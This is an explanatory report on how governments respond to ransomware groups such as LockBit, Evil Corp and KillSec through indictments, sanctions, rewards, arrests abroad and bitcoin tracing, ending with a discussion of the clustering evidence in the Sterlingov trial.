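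These records make it hard to doubt that Khoroshev wrote malware, but they do not show that he ran LockBit. The indictment says he used the handle Putinkrab in 2019, and KrebsOnSecurity found no obvious link between Putinkrab and the older identities. KrebsOnSecurity also started from the name and addresses that the government had supplied, so it could not independently confirm that the government had identified the right person.

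Jon DiMaggio, a security researcher who had befriended LockBitSupp online, provides better support for identifying him as Khoroshev. After the takedown, an anonymous source gave DiMaggio an email address said to be LockBitSupp's. He traced it to Khoroshev before the police published the name, although he was not certain, according to bdtechtube's *How a cybersecurity researcher befriended, then doxed, the leader of LockBit ransomware* (2025). This would be strong evidence if the source had no connection to the police, but outsiders cannot check that.

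The government has probably held back its best evidence, and no court has tested any of its evidence. Treasury called Khoroshev the "primary" operator of the LockBitSupp handle, and the FBI agent in Panev's case wrote that one or more developers controlled LockBit's forum account, "likely Khoroshev", so other people may have written some of the messages.

### What each measure does

An indictment is a formal accusation by a grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. It allows a court to issue an arrest warrant and the government to ask other countries to extradite the suspect. Prosecutors can keep it sealed so that the suspect travels unaware of it, or unseal it to warn everyone who deals with him. Khoroshev's indictment has 26 counts, with maximum sentences totaling 185 years, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Russian National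 with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*. Actual sentences can be far shorter, like the four years Goldberg and Martin each received.

A public reward targets the suspect's associates. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information about LockBit's leaders and $5 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of anyone taking part in its attacks. When Khoroshev was named, it offered up to another $10 million for help in catching him, and the FBI took tips through accounts called "FBISupp". The first reward is very unlikely to have led police to his name, because the department announced it on 21 February 2024 and the police claimed to know who he was two days later. Rewards may still make hiding harder, since anyone who learns where he is could earn a large sum by reporting it.

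A sanctions listing is an order by a government department and needs no trial. The British notice, reproduced in the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Financial Sanctions Update* (2024), uses the language of an intelligence judgement: "we assess" that Khoroshev was a senior leader. U.S. Treasury's *United States Sanctions Senior Leader of the LockBit Ransomware Group* (2024) sets out the American consequences. Anyone in the United States who holds his property must freeze and report it, and Americans may not deal with him. A foreign bank that knowingly handles significant transactions for him can lose the accounts it uses to move dollars.

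The notice also published his street address, passport number and tax number. Within hours, amateur investigators added more than a dozen credit card accounts and his Russian bank account numbers, according to KrebsOnSecurity. The notice could attract Russian tax inspectors, as well as Russian criminals who want a share of $100 million.

### Why a listing reaches the victim

Khoroshev probably kept little property in America, so the freeze may have cost him almost nothing. The ban on dealing with him matters much more, because it covers ransom payments and his victims are mostly law-abiding companies, many of them American.

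OFAC, the Treasury office that runs US sanctions, can also fine a company that did not know its money was going to a sanctioned person. In a September 2021 advisory, it warned that this applied to ransom payments and to the insurers, negotiators and payment firms that help with them. It said it would be more lenient with victims who had taken reasonable security precautions and promptly reported the attack to the police.

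A sanctions listing can cut off an affiliate's income without anyone arresting him. The victim's negotiator checks the group's name and payment addresses against the sanctions list. The British notice gives LockBitSupp as one of Khoroshev's aliases, so even a simple search for the handle finds him. If there is a match, the negotiator refuses the job, the insurer will not reimburse the ransom, and the victim's lawyers advise against paying. An affiliate gets nothing when the victim does not pay, so he has good reason to choose a group that is not on the list.

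Sanctions discourage ransom payments mainly through fear of fines. Through 2024 OFAC had not publicly penalised a ransomware victim for paying. If companies came to believe that it never would, more of them might risk paying, though insurers and negotiators, who handle many cases, have more to lose than a single victim.

Conti's case suggests that fear of sanctions can deter victims from paying even when a group has not been sanctioned. In February 2022 the group declared its support for the Russian government as the invasion of Ukraine began. The security company AdvIntel, which monitored the group's communications, reported that Conti then received almost no ransoms because victims worried about breaking sanctions. The group gave up the name that May. AdvIntel's claim is hard to verify, and a leak of Conti's internal chats was damaging the group at the same time.

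### Evil Corp's changes of name

A sanctions listing names a person or organisation, but a victim sees only the name on the ransom note. Evil Corp, the older Russian group with links to LockBit, is the longest test of how much this matters. In December 2019, when the group was using ransomware called BitPaymer, the United States sanctioned it, charged its leader, Maksim Yakubets, and offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

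Over the next two years researchers linked five new names to the group: WastedLocker, Hades, Phoenix Locker, PayloadBIN and Macaw. PayloadBIN imitated the branding of Babuk, a different gang. A criminal who was not worried about the sanctions list would have little reason to use such disguises, because a new name has no record of giving working keys to victims who pay.

The disguises sometimes worked. When WastedLocker hit the navigation company Garmin in July 2020, one response firm refused to negotiate because of the sanctions, according to Sky News, but Garmin obtained a decryption key through another. In March 2021 Phoenix Locker hit the insurer CNA Financial, which reportedly paid $40 million. CNA said the group behind the attack was not on any sanctions list. Researchers had found that Phoenix Locker was closely related to Evil Corp's earlier code, but similar code doesn't prove who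 received the money.

By 2022 the security company Mandiant had concluded that hackers connected to Evil Corp had become LockBit affiliates. An affiliate's victims see only the LockBit name, and LockBit was not under sanctions at the time. Britain's National Crime Agency later named Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, Yakubets's deputy, as one such affiliate and said he had tried to extort at least $100 million from LockBit victims.

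The sanctions did not stop Evil Corp, but they made it spend effort on disguises and, at LockBit's usual rate, hand over a fifth of each ransom. This was a loss for a group that had owned its own ransomware. The 2024 sanctions on Khoroshev then made LockBit much less useful as a disguise.

In February 2024 the US sanctioned Ivan Kondratiev, a LockBit affiliate who also had ties to the ransomware groups REvil, RansomEXX and Avaddon, according to the U.S. Treasury's *United States Sanctions Affiliates of Russia-Based LockBit Ransomware Group* (2024). A victim could pay a group that no government had sanctioned and still send 80% of the money to him.

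### Listings that come late

Many listings have come too late to affect payments to the group concerned.

| Target | Crime or closure | Public naming | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot and Conti members | Both names retired by May 2022 | Seven people in February 2023, eleven more in September 2023 | 9 and 16 months after Conti closed |
| Aleksandr Ermakov | Medibank theft, October 2022 | Sanctions, January 2024 | 15 months |
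| Volodymyr Tymoshchuk | Alleged attacks ended October 2021 | US charges and reward, September 2025 | Almost four years |
| First VPN and its administrator | Takedown, May 2026 | Sanctions, July 2026 | About two months |

Ermakov was the first person Australia sanctioned over a cyberattack, and the United States and Britain sanctioned him on the same day. Medibank had refused to pay, so the sanctions had no ransom payment to block and could only affect his later work. The US action against Tymoshchuk, alleged administrator of the Nefilim ransomware, came even longer after the alleged attacks. Particle.news' *U.S. Unseals Indictment, Posts $11 Million Reward for Alleged Ransomware Administrator* describes a reward offered years after his alleged campaigns had ended.

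The most recent ransomware sanctions, dated 13 July 2026, target suppliers. The US sanctioned First VPN, which had hidden the origin of ransomware attacks, and its Ukrainian administrator, Dmytro Rashevskyi. It also sanctioned Yegeniy Silayev, a Belarusian who sold cryptors, programs that disguise malware so that security software lets it through. Rashevskyi had used the false names "Maksim Sorin" and "Roman Chabanenko" to buy servers from companies that might otherwise have turned him away, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* (2026). Publishing the names lets those companies check their customer records. Britain and the EU announced their own sanctions alongside the US, including some against people behind the infostealer Lumma, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service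 and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support* (2026). These sanctions put less direct pressure on ransom payments than the one against Khoroshev, because victims do not pay ransoms to VPN sellers.

### Does naming a man in Russia change anything?

Mikhail Matveev, known as Wazawaka, is the obvious case for saying that these measures do not work. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) had published his name in January 2022. A New Jersey grand jury indicted him in December 2022, and the US unsealed the charges, sanctioned him and offered up to $10 million in May 2023. Prosecutors accused him of attacks with LockBit, Babuk and Hive, beginning with one on a New Jersey law enforcement agency in June 2020. The Record reported that he had denied in an interview carrying out the Babuk attack on Washington's police force. He stayed in Russia. In the IRS's *Russian national charged with ransomware attacks against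 critical infrastructure*, an FBI official conceded that Matveev might feel safe for now but added that "the safe harbor may not exist forever".

In late 2024 Russia charged Matveev too, with creating malware used to extort companies. The interior ministry did not name the suspect, but a state news agency, citing anonymous sources, identified him. Matveev reportedly told a researcher that he had paid two fines and that the authorities had taken a substantial amount of his cryptocurrency (The Record's *Ransomware suspect Wazawaka reportedly arrested by Russia*). About a month after Ermakov's listing, reports emerged that Russian police had detained him and two others over SugarLocker, a different ransomware.

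The American and Australian notices deserve only limited credit for this. Neither Russian case was about the foreign victims named in the notices, and Russian police had their own reasons to act, including the money. But being named makes a rich criminal easier to find for officials who want to prosecute him or take a cut of his money.

Charges more clearly restrict travel. By September 2024 the US had charged seven people over LockBit. Panev was in custody in Israel, and two affiliates, Mikhail Vasiliev and Ruslan Astamirov, had pleaded guilty in American courts. The other four, including Khoroshev and Matveev, were all Russian nationals still at large. Charges work well against people who live in or visit a country that will arrest them, but unsealing an indictment warns the rest not to travel.

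The effect on partners is harder to judge. The May 2024 indictment says LockBit came back "greatly diminished", but that could only reflect the February takedown, since Khoroshev had not yet been named. LockBit's later decline followed both the takedown and the sanctions, so it does not show how many partners the sanctions alone drove away. The LockBit name evidently still had some value, because Khoroshev kept it when he could have changed it, as Evil Corp did.

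Naming a suspect can also remove a reason for him to stop. A man facing charges in America who cannot safely leave Russia gains little by retiring, and he depends more than before on the goodwill of Russian officials. Treasury says that sanctions are meant to change behaviour and that listed people can apply for removal. To be removed, Khoroshev would have to give up LockBit and convince three governments that he had done so, and he would still face the American indictment.

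## Safe havens and arrests abroad

Khoroshev is safe from an American court as long as he stays in Russia. Several people who worked with LockBit lived or travelled elsewhere, and police arrested them. Members of REvil, Conti, Ryuk and Hive were caught in the same way and imprisoned in the United States.

### Why Russia is a safe haven

Article 61 of Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens without exception, but this only partly explains why Russia is a safe haven for ransomware groups. Ukraine's constitution contains a similar ban, and France does not extradite its citizens to the United States either, yet both countries can try a citizen at home for crimes against foreigners. Russian prosecutors could do the same, but the REvil members whom the FSB arrested in 2022 never stood trial for extorting Kaseya's customers.

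Criminals behave as if they know what Russian officials will tolerate. Russian-language crime forums explicitly allow members to operate freely if they avoid Russia and the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, according to BushidoToken's security blog post *Analysis of Counter-Ransomware Activities in 2024*. In May 2021, the founders of Ransom Cartel followed this rule when they advertised on such a forum for access to company networks anywhere outside the CIS, according to The Hacker News' *Ransom Cartel Creator Gets 16 Years in Prison for Operating Ransomware-as-a-Service* (2026). ALPHV kept its ban on attacking CIS countries when it lifted its other bans.

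The evidence for this rule is strong because the criminals wrote it down, but it only shows what they think will keep them out of trouble. Nobody has published an agreement with Russian officials, and the rule could exist without one, since police in any country take more interest in a criminal when local victims complain.

There is good evidence that a few groups have ties to the security services, but little for the rest. In October 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned members of Evil Corp along with Eduard Benderskiy, a former FSB official who is reportedly the father-in-law of its leader, Maksim Yakubets. BushidoToken concluded that Benderskiy protected the group. No court has tested that intelligence judgement, though three governments acted on it.

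American prosecutors made a broader claim in the case of Deniss Zolotarjovs, a Latvian who lived in Moscow and extorted companies with former members of Conti. They said that many members of his group were former Russian law enforcement officers who used their connections to search government databases, intimidate critics and recruit, according to Help Net Security's *Conti ransomware gang member sentenced to 102 months in prison* (2026). Zolotarjovs pleaded guilty, so no trial tested this claim either. Even if true, it would not by itself show that the Russian state directed or protected the group.

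Russian police do sometimes arrest cybercriminals. Besides Matveev and the SugarLocker suspects, they detained nearly 100 people in October 2024 over a payment system and a cryptocurrency exchange that criminals used. BushidoToken considered the ransomware arrests mostly symbolic, because dozens of Russian-speaking gangs carried on, and suggested that the arrested men might have lacked FSB connections or failed to pay for protection. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the pattern, since officials seem able to stop tolerating one criminal while leaving others alone.

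### From a sealed charge to an American court

An arrest abroad usually starts with a sealed charge and an arrest warrant. American prosecutors announced the charges against Panev in December 2024, four months after Israeli police arrested him.

Prosecutors then need police in another country to act. If they do not know where the suspect is, they can ask Interpol for a red notice, which asks police in all its member countries to find and hold the person. Interpol cannot order an arrest, and each country decides what legal weight to give the notice. In January 2026, investigators put the alleged Russian organiser of a ransomware group on a wanted list through Interpol, while police searched the homes of two other suspects in western Ukraine, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement tracks ransomware group blamed for massive financial losses* (2026). Russia is an Interpol member, so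 a notice can warn the suspect. When prosecutors know where a suspect lives or is about to travel, they can send a sealed request straight to that country instead.

Police can catch a suspect at a border by entering his passport details in a database, which alerts the officer who scans the passport. If the suspect normally lives in Russia, they may have only a week or two to arrest him while he is abroad. A suspected LockBit developer was arrested on holiday in 2024 at France's request, according to SecurityWeek's *More LockBit Hackers Arrested, Unmasked as Law Enforcement Seizes Servers*.

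The first arrest is usually provisional, which lets police hold the suspect until the full extradition papers arrive. Treaties set a deadline for the papers, often 60 days in US treaties. Israeli police arrested Panev on a provisional arrest request, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Dual Russian And Israeli National As Developer Of Lockbit Ransomware*. A local court then checks, among other things, that the alleged acts are crimes in both countries, and the government usually makes the final decision. Extradition took seven months for Panev, eight for Zolotarjovs and about 13 for Maksim Silnikau, the founder of Ransom Cartel.

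The table lists the main cases since 2021 in which police outside the United States made the arrest.

| Person and group | Arrest | Main US charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastien Vachon-Desjardins, NetWalker affiliate | Canada, January 2021 | Computer and wire fraud conspiracy | 20 years, October 2022 |
| Yaroslav Vasinskyi, REvil affiliate | Poland, October 2021 | Computer fraud and money laundering conspiracy | 13 years 7 months, May 2024 |
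| Maksim Silnikau, Ransom Cartel founder | Spain, July 2023 | Seven counts over running the service | Convicted on three; 16 years, August 2026 |
| Oleksii Lytvynenko, Conti | Ireland, July 2023 | Wire fraud conspiracy | 4 years, September 2026 |
| Deniss Zolotarjovs, ex-Conti group | Georgia, December 2023 | Money laundering and wire fraud conspiracy | 8 years 6 months, May 2026 |
| Aleksei Volkov, access broker | Italy, 2024 | Computer fraud conspiracy, identity theft | 6 years 9 months, March 2026 |
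| Evgenii Ptitsyn, Phobos administrator | South Korea; extradited November 2024 | Wire fraud conspiracy | Pleaded guilty; sentencing set for July 2026 |
| Artem Stryzhak, Nefilim and Hive affiliate | Spain, June 2024 | Computer fraud conspiracy | 5 years 10 months, October 2026 |
| Rostislav Panev, alleged LockBit developer | Israel, August 2024 | Computer fraud conspiracy | Extradited March 2025; held for trial |
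| Karen Vardanyan, Ryuk | Ukraine, 2025 | Ransomware attacks and extortion | 2 years, September 2026 |
| Daniil Kasatkin, alleged negotiator | France, June 2025 | Computer fraud conspiracy | Returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange, January 2026 |
| Fouad Eltibrizi, alleged KillSec member | Britain, September 2026 | Hacking and extortion | Awaiting extradition |

Prison sentences do not follow a defendant's rank. Vachon-Desjardins, an affiliate, received a longer sentence (The Hacker News, *LockBit Developer*, 2024) than Silnikau, who built a whole service. Vardanyan got two years although his team had taken at least $15 million in ransoms (Greig, *Ryuk ransomware operator gets 2-year sentence after extorting victims for $1.2 million*, 2026). Lytvynenko got four years (US Department of Justice, *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy*, 2026), the same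 sentence as Goldberg and Martin.

Some Russians do leave the safe haven. Volkov, who sold access to ransomware groups, went to Italy, according to Help Net Security's *Russian initial access broker helped ransomware gangs extort millions* (2026). Ptitsyn's Phobos service had collected more than $39 million in ransoms, according to *Гражданин России признал вину в кибервымогательстве на $39 млн* (2026). Ilya Angelov, who had helped run a botnet whose operators sold access to ransomware criminals, travelled to the United States voluntarily to face charges. He was sentenced to two years, fined $100,000 and ordered to forfeit $1.6 million, according to Help Net Security's *Botnet operator behind $14 million in ransomware extortion payments gets 24 months* (2026).

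Russians arrested abroad may also be sent home early in prisoner exchanges. In August 2024 Western countries released two Russian hackers, Roman Seleznev and Vladislav Klyushin, in a large exchange. Seleznev had received 27 years in 2017 for stealing payment card data, and Klyushin nine years in 2023 for trading on hacked company information. Neither case involved ransomware, but France also exchanged a ransomware suspect, the professional basketball player Daniil Kasatkin, for Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher jailed in Russia. French police had arrested Kasatkin at America's request on suspicion of negotiating ransoms, which he denied. Because of the exchange, no American court heard the evidence against him. If such exchanges become common, Russian suspects will have less to fear from an arrest, and the Kremlin will have more reason to detain foreigners.

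### KillSec and its alleged 16-year-old operator

KillSec appeared in 2024 and stole data from hospitals, governments and financial companies, sometimes encrypting it as well. Its ransomware service was one of the cheapest available and had a control panel that affiliates with little skill could use, according to Reddick's *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader* (2026). Investigators said the group used AI to build and maintain its infrastructure and to find victims, according to Gulf News' *Police dismantle ransomware gang allegedly run by a 16-year-old*.

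In March 2025 KillSec gave a company in Puerto Rico seven days to pay. The company did not reply, and the group published about 180 gigabytes of its data. FBI agents in San Juan then asked Spain's Civil Guard to help find members who might live in Spain. Catalan police were investigating a different attack, and Hamburg police led the international inquiry. The Civil Guard located the main suspect with the help of a profile photo, according to Clubic's *À 16 ans, il est soupçonné d’avoir dirigé un groupe de ransomware*.

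On 16 September 2026 a grand jury in Puerto Rico indicted Fouad Eltibrizi, a Dutch citizen living in Britain, according to Infobae's *Un acusado en Puerto Rico de ciberestafa es detenido en Reino Unido* (2026). British police arrested him in Manchester two weeks later, and he faces up to ten years in prison. On the day of his arrest, police in Spain, Greece, Romania and Britain searched eight homes. They arrested a 24-year-old man in Romania and a 16-year-old Romanian in Alicante, who is suspected of being KillSec's administrator and main operator. Investigators had also identified a suspected developer, who turned 18 in August, but had not arrested him when they announced the operation. No court has convicted any of them, and Spain tries 16-year-olds in juvenile courts, which impose much lighter penalties.

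Official announcements attributed almost 1,000 attacks to KillSec, including attempts. Investigators regarded about 500 as successful and warned that the number could change. The security company Group-IB, which helped with the investigation, counted 274 victims that KillSec had named publicly, according to *Police Target KillSec Ransomware Group with Arrests and Seizures* (Muncaster, 2026).

Police also took five servers and secured at least 110 terabytes of stolen data. This stops KillSec from publishing the data from those machines. But the group had advertised data for sale at prices from $5,000 to $500,000, and police cannot recall any copies it had already sold.

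Group-IB's chief executive argued that criminals can replace servers in weeks but cannot replace the people who build the platform and approve every attack. His company sells such investigations, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. KillSec should be a fair test of his claim, because a small core team approved each build of the ransomware and police say they have arrested the person in charge. However, the suspected developer was still free, and it would take a few months without new victims to show that the group has ended.

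### The Ukrainian arrests of November 2026

On 18 November 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors announced a case against a group of at least 27 people from Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Russia and other countries. Police had carried out 66 searches in Kyiv and 11 regions with the help of American officers, and had detained four people they described as key members. UNN's *Ukraine and the FBI expose a hacker network extorting over $40 million* reports that at least 28 companies had paid the group more than $40.5 million, an average of about $1.4 million each.

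The attackers usually began by phoning an employee, posing as the company's IT support staff, and persuading the employee to reveal a password or install remote access software. One caller kept the employee talking while an accomplice broke in, and the group had also built a platform that generated voice messages with AI, according to Help Net Security's *Ukraine arrests key members of ransomware gang that extorted $40.5 million*. In one attack they stole 1.4 terabytes of data from an American company, demanded $10 million and received $5 million.

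Court files name the ransomware as Chaos, according to TecnoAndroid's *Ransomware da 40 milioni*. Obozrevatel's *Вымогали 60 млн долларов* reports that Ukrainian cyber police had traced the people behind Chaos through three earlier names, Quantum, Royal and BlackSuit, by the time an international operation seized BlackSuit's websites in July 2025. The court files reportedly also describe a $5 million payment in June 2026, almost a year later. If both accounts are right, losing the websites did not stop these criminals from collecting large ransoms.

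The four detainees face up to 15 years in prison for participation in a criminal organisation and unauthorised interference with computer systems. They will probably stand trial in Ukraine if they are Ukrainian citizens. Vardanyan, an Armenian, did not have that protection from trial abroad when police arrested him in Kyiv. Officials said the group included former Conti members but have not confirmed that any of the four detainees is a former member.

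Police found nearly $370,000 and €20,000 in cash, about 1% of the known ransoms. They still have to find at least 23 members of the group. Prosecutors linked the group to a wider network of more than 60 people in eight jurisdictions.

In November 2023 Ukrainian police arrested the alleged ringleader of a network that had attacked more than 1,800 victims in 71 countries, according to Eurojust's *Ransomware group dismantled in Ukraine in a major international operation* (2023). Ransomware criminals therefore have much less protection in Ukraine than in Russia, although many speak Russian and feel at home in both countries.

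### How many people arrests can reach

No public dataset shows where all known ransomware criminals live, so the share that arrests can reach has to come from individual cases.

| Group | People investigators had identified or counted | Within reach of cooperating police |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit, US charges by the end of 2024 | 7 | 3 in custody (43%) |
| Group behind the January 2026 searches | More than 20 | 7 living in Ukraine (at most a third) |
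| Ukrainian case, November 2026 | At least 27 | 4 detained (at most 15%) |

The middle row uses Ukrainian prosecutors' figures from UNN's *International operation*, which appears to describe the same group as the January searches. The LockBit figure makes arrests look more effective than they were, because the seven were a small part of a group with 194 known affiliates, and the few further arrests in Europe barely change the proportion. These are also cases in which police had some success. Across all groups, arrests probably reach well under a third of the people investigators know about.

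Arrests abroad reach leaders less often than affiliates. Khoroshev, Yakubets and Volodymyr Tymoshchuk, the alleged Nefilim administrator, are still free. Stryzhak, who paid Tymoshchuk's group 20% of his ransoms, was living in Barcelona while he attacked companies, according to *Nefilim, Hive ransomware operator given five-year-plus sentence after guilty plea* (Greig, 2026). Ransomware-as-a-service makes this division easy because an operator in Russia can recruit affiliates anywhere without meeting them.

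People can join the ransomware business without the safety of living in Russia. Goldberg and Martin lived in the United States, Eltibrizi in Britain, and KillSec's suspected administrator in Spain. The main difficulty in arresting people like them is usually identifying them, and once investigators have a name, an ordinary arrest can follow within weeks. These cases don't show how common it is for ransomware criminals to live in the West, because police could only arrest those within reach.

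## Tracing ransom payments and seizing them

Khoroshev can avoid arrest by staying in Russia, but a public ledger records his coins. Most ransomware groups take payment in bitcoin, whose ledger, the blockchain, lists the amount, time and addresses of every transaction, but no names. Investigators have become good at tracing ransoms through it. They have had much less success seizing the money. The recoveries announced from 2021 to 2023 come to about 1% of the ransoms that victims are known to have paid since 2019.

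### How a bitcoin payment works

A bitcoin address holds separate sums, called outputs, each left there by an earlier transaction. It has no running balance like a bank account's. To pay someone, the owner uses up one or more outputs completely and creates new ones. A person with a single output of 10 bitcoin who wants to pay 2 must spend all 10, sending 2 to the payee and the rest, less a small network fee, back to himself as change. Investigators can therefore trace every output back through the transactions that funded it.

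Investigators draw three main inferences from this record. The most widely accepted is co-spending, which Judge Randolph Moss explained in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) in *United States v. Sterlingov*. If a transaction draws on several addresses, the sender needed the private key to each of them, so one person or organisation probably owns them all. Investigators repeat this over many transactions to build a cluster, a group of addresses with one presumed owner.

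The second inference identifies which output of a transaction is the payer's change. Sometimes the change returns to the address that paid, which leaves little doubt about whose it is. More often, wallet software sends it to a new address, and the investigator has to decide which of two outputs is the payment. A round sum is more likely to be the payment, while an odd sum at a previously unused address is more likely to be the change.

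The third applies to ransomware-as-a-service, where operators and affiliates split each ransom in fixed percentages. Cable and colleagues looked for splits in round percentages up to three transactions after each payment. Such splits appeared in 59% of the payments in the largest set they identified themselves. In the remaining cases, the criminals may have laundered the money before dividing it.

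### A ransom from payment to exchange

Suppose a negotiator pays a ransom of 10 bitcoin to address R, and the operators take 20%. The letters in the table stand for addresses, and steps 2 and 3 each have a fee of 0.0001 bitcoin.

| Step | Coins spent | Coins created | What an investigator infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The negotiator's coins | 10 at R | R received a ransom, because the victim reported the address |
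| 2 | 10 from R | 2 at D, 7.9999 at A | D belongs to the operators and A to the affiliate |
| 3 | 7.9999 from A, 1 from B | 5 at X, 3.9998 at C | A and B have one owner, and C probably holds his change |
| 4 | 5 from X, with coins from hundreds of other addresses | One large sum at E | E belongs to an exchange, and X is a customer's deposit address |

Nobody had reported address B, but after step 3 it appears to belong to the same affiliate, so the 1 bitcoin there may have come from another victim.

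Step 4 happens because an exchange usually gives each customer his own deposit address and regularly sweeps all the deposits into a few large addresses. The ledger then no longer shows which coins are the affiliate's. The exchange credits 5 bitcoin to his account in its own books, and he can sell them and withdraw ordinary money. To identify him, investigators have to ask the exchange who owns X.

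By this point the ransom and the extra bitcoin are in three places. The exchange controls 5 bitcoin and can freeze them if a court orders it to. The affiliate has almost 4 more at C, and the operators have 2 at D. Nobody can move the coins at C or D without the private keys.

### Putting names to addresses

A trace is useful only if some of the addresses have labels. Victims provide the first labels by reporting the addresses they paid. Ransomwhere, a public dataset of these reports, covers about $278 million in ransoms. Leaks provide more labels. Researchers took 666 addresses from Conti's internal chats, and the negotiation chats in the LockBit database stolen in 2025 contained 25.

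Investigators also make test payments, sending coins undercover through a criminal service to learn which addresses it uses. Software can then look for other addresses that belong with them. Exchange records are the most useful because they may contain a customer's real name, and they also help investigators check the software's labels. Luke Scholl, an FBI analyst, told the court in the Sterlingov case that exchanges' answers to subpoenas regularly confirmed those labels, according to Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024).

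Cable and colleagues identified ransom addresses by tracing payments from the victims' side. Criminals try to hide their tracks after a payment, but a negotiator who buys coins for victims has less reason to hide where the money came from. Two clusters of addresses, probably belonging to one negotiator and the trading desk it used, had funded 41% of the known payments to ransomware-as-a-service groups in the Ransomwhere dataset. The researchers listed every address these clusters had paid and kept those that had received at least 1 bitcoin, had no more than five incoming transactions and were connected to known ransomware addresses. This gave them 465 new ransom addresses, which had received $401 million.

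The same method may not work again. The clusters stopped making payments soon after an earlier paper described them, possibly because the negotiator had read it. Or the trading desk may have closed for unrelated reasons, since some analysis tools linked the clusters to Genesis, a company that stopped trading in September 2023.

### Where LockBit's ransoms went

Castaño and colleagues traced the payments in the stolen LockBit database through the ledger up to the end of May 2025. The operators had prepared 59,975 bitcoin addresses to receive their commissions, but only 19 had received money. Nineteen of the addresses that affiliates had given to victims had also received money, 6.77 bitcoin in total, or about $700,000 at the price the researchers used. This is a small sample from a weak period for the group, since LockBit's addresses had received more than $125 million in the 19 months before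 Operation Cronos.

Almost every time, between 19% and 20% of the ransom went as commission to a new address from the operators' list, often almost immediately after the victim paid. This money mostly stayed there. The rest of the ransom either returned to the address the victim had paid or went to a new change address. When it returned, the affiliate sometimes waited up to a week before emptying the address, perhaps in case the victim sent more.

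Affiliates' money reached exchanges quickly. About 1.78 bitcoin, or 26% of what the victims had paid, went straight to three exchanges. Much of the rest ended up in two large addresses, each controlled by a known exchange, as in step 4 of the example.

LockBit's operators therefore held on to their bitcoin while its affiliates cashed out. The 2,200 unspent bitcoins that the National Crime Agency could see but not seize in 2024 also fit this pattern. An affiliate's money is easier to seize because a company holds it for a while, and that company may be subject to court orders.

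### How clustering goes wrong

The co-spending rule fails if several people fund one transaction together. In a CoinJoin, five strangers might each put in 1 bitcoin and receive 1 bitcoin at a new address. Each of them signs only for their own coins, so nobody needs anyone else's private key. An investigator who applied the rule anyway would conclude that all five were one person, and would attribute to that person every other address already linked to any of them. Analysis software can recognise many CoinJoins by their equal outputs and leave them out, but people can design joint transactions that look ordinary.

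Exchanges can cause much larger errors. The two exchange addresses at the end of LockBit's trail had together received almost 500,000 bitcoin, nearly all of it from people with no connection to LockBit. A researcher who mistook either one for the group's own wallet would attribute more than $20 billion to LockBit instead of the $700,000 traced.

To check for false positives, Cable and colleagues compared their results with labels from a second analysis company, whose data they had not used to find the payments. Eight of their 1,013 addresses, which accounted for 0.4% of the money, were probably not ransom addresses because they had sent most of their funds to low-risk destinations such as ordinary exchanges. The second company had little information on another 51, so the share of wrong addresses could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 6%. The check also depends on the company's labels being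 right and not coming from the same public reports.

Missing addresses have distorted ransom totals more than wrong ones. Chainalysis's estimate for 2020, for example, more than doubled as more payments came to light. Checking the addresses already on a list can't measure what is still missing.

### The challenge in United States v. Sterlingov

The most thorough court test of these methods came in the money-laundering case against Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish citizen accused of running the mixer Bitcoin Fog. The government's experts had used Reactor, a Chainalysis program, to link more than 900,000 addresses to the service. Reactor groups addresses by co-spending and by behaviour typical of particular services, then adds labels from exchanges, leaks and court documents.

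Sterlingov's lawyers called Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing program, junk science because nobody had peer-reviewed it and it had no known error rate. Their expert, Jonelle Still of the competing firm CipherTrace, called Reactor's attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees the industry, according to Fortune (2024).

In February 2024 Judge Moss let the jury hear the evidence. He accepted that Chainalysis kept no central record of its errors and that researchers had not reviewed every technique, but he found its Reactor program highly reliable and, if anything, too cautious. Co-spending had wide academic support. Scholl had traced undercover payments by hand and got the same answers as Reactor, and a competitor's software had produced similar, though not identical, clusters. Sterlingov had acknowledged in pretrial testimony that Reactor correctly linked Bitcoin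 Fog to his accounts.

The government also reported that a cooperating defendant had reviewed a set of clustered addresses and confirmed 99.9146% of them. At the same rate, about 770 of the 900,000 addresses in the Bitcoin Fog cluster would be wrongly included. That would hardly affect a case about a whole service, but an error could matter a great deal to the owner of one of those addresses. The rate comes from a single review, and it may not hold for criminals who try harder to defeat clustering.

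Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* explains that a 2023 note to the federal rule on expert evidence advises judges to obtain an estimate of a method's error rate where possible. Moss did not insist on a general error rate, but other judges may be stricter. Moss did urge that the defence be given a fuller account of Reactor's behavioural techniques than it had first received, and it was, according to a court text published by The Volokh Conspiracy. *Problems with Heuristics in Crypto Tracing*, a piece by a criminal defence firm, advises lawyers to demand lists of the program's known false positives.

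The jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and he received 12 and a half years in prison, according to L33tz and Baydakova. An appeals court heard his case on 12 May 2026. Dreid (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Asks Why Gov't Used 'Toxic' Detail In Crypto Trial* that the judges seemed unsure how to rule.

Ransom seizures rarely face this kind of scrutiny. A seizure warrant requires only probable cause, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the judge usually hears only from the government. The owner can contest the forfeiture afterwards, but an affiliate in Russia would have to claim the ransom as his own in an American court.

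### Three ways to take the coins

Nobody can order the bitcoin network to cancel or reverse a payment. To seize coins, authorities have to get the private key themselves or find someone who has it and will obey them.

If investigators obtain the key directly, they can sign a transaction that sends the coins to their own address. They need to do this quickly, because the criminals can still use their own copy of the key. The struggle over ALPHV's Tor address worked the same way, except that a bitcoin transfer is final, so the first side to move the coins keeps them.

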